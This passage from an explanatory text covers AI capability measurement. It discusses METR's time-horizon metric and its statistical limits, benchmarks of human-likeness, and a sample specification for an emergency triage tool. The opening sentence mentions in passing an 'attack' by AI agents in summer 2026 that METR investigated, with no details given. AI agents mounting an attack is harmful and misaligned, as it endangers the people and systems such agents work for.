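METR, the organisation that investigated the agents' attack in the summer of 2026, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure of AI systems, the 50 per cent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended. A program's horizon would be the same whether it finished a two-hour task in five minutes or in a day.

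Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. Several engineers try each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of 20 and 80 minutes give a task length of 40. For 29 per cent of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks, usually several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

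log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t* minutes, α reflects the system's overall ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a system has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6. Its 50 per cent horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon is about 26 minutes, and its 99 per cent horizon is about 38 seconds. All three describe the same system, though the last is a rough extrapolation because few tests are that short. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the wide gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. A programmer who checks every result may be happy with the 50 per cent horizon, but a bank that lets an agent change its payment system overnight needs a much higher success rate,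 and the unit doesn't determine how high.

A system with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours tends to succeed consistently on about half of two-hour tasks and fail consistently on the rest, so its users would want to know which tasks it can do. If it had an even chance on every task of that length, repeated attempts at one task would often have mixed results. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the standard model implies that about 60 per cent of the sets of attempts should be all successes or all failures, but the true figure is 83 per cent.

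The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people may not mean the same increase in difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between task length and difficulty to curve, and their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did. In their model, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This doesn't refute the overall trend, because when they plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, the chart looked almost the same as METR's.

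Measuring tasks by how long they take people also has an upper limit. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving systems with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines. Nobody knows whether difficulty will rise steadily with length beyond that. For some tasks, human time is a poor measure of difficulty at any length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives the example of simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly and AI systems may not.

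METR still has to decide which people to time, but the choice matters less here than in a claim of human-level performance. If slower engineers took twice as long on every task, every system's horizon would double, but the ranking of the systems and the rate of growth would stay the same. The choice would matter more if the engineers were slow only at some kinds of task. METR creates a similar problem by timing only successful attempts. If two engineers finish a task in an hour and three give up, METR records an hour, although most of the engineers couldn't do the task.

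### When likeness is the right target

None of these methods would help a novelist who wants a program to react to her draft as readers would, including those who miss the joke. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, defend human-likeness as a goal for work of this kind. A psychologist who builds a model of the mind wants it to make the mistakes people make. A company that tests a product on simulated customers needs them to disagree as real customers do. And someone who works beside a robot can coordinate with it more easily if she can anticipate its behavior.

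The argument for human-likeness is strongest where there is no correct answer apart from what people think, such as whether a joke is funny or a remark is rude. It does not extend to tasks like predicting the shape of a protein, where copying human errors would only do harm.

Measuring human-likeness requires asking people, and Ying and colleagues found that many benchmarks do not reflect what people say. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations. They then recruited 117 people online, who answered on a slider from 0 to 100 and rated their confidence. On average, people agreed with the benchmarks' official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was 88 per cent on simple ethical questions but only 45 per cent on whether a remark was supportive, when guessing would give 50. A model that scored 100 per cent on the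 benchmark of supportive remarks would therefore have to disagree with most people. For example, people gave one remark that it labelled unsupportive an average rating of 69, well towards the supportive end.

The study gives good reason to distrust the labels, but its data are a poor basis for new ones. Each question had about ten answers, so if half the respondents called a remark supportive, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points either way. The participants all came from one online platform, and Atari and colleagues' results suggest that people elsewhere might answer differently. Ying and colleagues themselves point out that people may disagree because a question is badly worded or because it is hard.

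They recommend comparing the whole spread of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people think an act is acceptable and 40 per cent do not. If the official answer is "acceptable", a model that always gives that answer scores 100 per cent, while one that gives it 60 per cent of the time scores 60. Yet the second model is the better simulation of the public. One suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance answers must move to turn one spread into the other. With "not acceptable" as 0 and "acceptable" as 1, the distance is 0.4 for the first model and zero for the second.

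A model could match the spread of people's answers by choosing at random each time, but individual people are more consistent than that, so matching the spread isn't enough. When a photograph of a dress divided the internet over its colours, each viewer was quite sure which colours she saw. When a model simulates a particular person, Ying and colleagues therefore want it to answer related questions as that person would, so that the public's spread of opinion comes from adding up many consistent individuals.

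They also advise researchers to state exactly which ability a test measures and to use richer tasks. Puzzles like the one about Sally's marble can show when a child begins to understand false beliefs, but a language model's training data probably includes the puzzle and its answer. A review they cite found 220 different tasks and measures for the understanding of other minds, so success at one of them is little evidence of that understanding in general.

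### How much of the human reference remains

Ying and colleagues deliberately put people at the centre, but methods meant to do without people also rely on them. McCoy and colleagues compared a model only with itself, on common and rare versions of a task, but how common a version was depended on how often people had written about it. The model's failures were informative partly because a person who could do one version could do the other.

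Zhou and colleagues began with a list of abilities drawn from human psychology and studies of animals and machines. They dropped working memory and processing speed, which they thought revealed little about AI, though Hendrycks and colleagues kept both in their definition of AGI. But their scale for volume still depends on how long a fully competent person would need, and Romero and colleagues have since tied the levels to the share of the world's people who would succeed. METR also defines its unit as human time.

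Only universal intelligence comes close to defining intelligence without reference to people. Its formula doesn't mention them, but Legg and Hutter required any definition to cover the essence of human intelligence, and someone has to choose the programming language the formula depends on. In making the measure this independent of people, they also made it impossible to calculate.

Most of these references to people are harmless. Human text helps explain how a language model behaves, and human time is a convenient measure of a job's size. An engineer can use both without having to build something that resembles a person.

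### A specification for a triage tool

An engineer who wants to avoid a weakly specified target has to write down what the system is for. In emergency department triage, for example, a nurse decides how soon each patient must see a doctor. The target "as good as an experienced nurse" would leave open which nurse, at what hour and in what respects. The table shows what a hospital might write instead. The figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to set them with its doctors and patients.

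| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Use the nurse's note and the patient's vital signs to recommend one of three categories: see at once, see within an hour, or can wait. The nurse decides. |
| Limits | Adults only. Answer within ten seconds. Make no recommendation if a vital sign is missing or the note is unclear, but do this for no more than one patient in ten. |
| Tolerated errors | Tell no more than 1 in 200 patients who need care at once that they can wait. Rate no more than 1 in 4 of those who can wait as more urgent. Meet both limits in every age group and for every first language. |
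| Comparison | Compare nurses who use the tool with nurses at the same hospital who don't, on day and night shifts. Doctors who don't know which patients had the tool review the records afterwards. |

The two error limits differ because a missed heart attack can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually just wastes some of a doctor's time. False alarms still need a limit, because a tool that marked every patient as urgent would never miss anyone but would be useless.

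The stricter limit also determines the size of the test. If a tool makes no mistakes in *n* cases, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 200, the tool would have to assess 600 urgent patients without a mistake. If one arrival in twenty is that urgent, the hospital needs records of about 12,000 arrivals, and more for each group it wants to check separately. A demonstration on fifty interesting cases is too small to show such a low error rate.

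Before the trial, the methods described above can help find faults cheaply. Following McCoy and colleagues, testers could rewrite ordinary complaints in unusual words, or use notes in which common symptoms come from a rare illness, to see whether the tool tends towards the familiar answer. They could also rate a few hundred old notes on the scales of Zhou and colleagues and look for demands that exceed the tool's abilities. METR's unit would help little, because triage takes a nurse a few minutes whether the case is easy or hard.

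The nurses need to know when to overrule the tool, though it does not have to think or hesitate as they do. The hospital could test this by asking them to guess, before they see each recommendation, whether it will be right. If they can't guess better than chance after a month, the tool's failures are too unpredictable for them to catch, and a slightly less accurate tool with more obvious weaknesses might be safer.

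The error limits and the comparison with nurses can also give conflicting results. Suppose that nurses alone tell 1 in 50 urgent patients to wait, the tool alone tells 1 in 100, and nurses using the tool tell 1 in 120. The tool has failed its limit of 1 in 200, yet rejecting it would put more patients in danger. The specification should therefore state in advance what each result will be used to decide. The hospital could use the comparison to decide whether nurses get the tool as a second opinion, and the limit to decide whether the tool may ever sort patients without a nurse.
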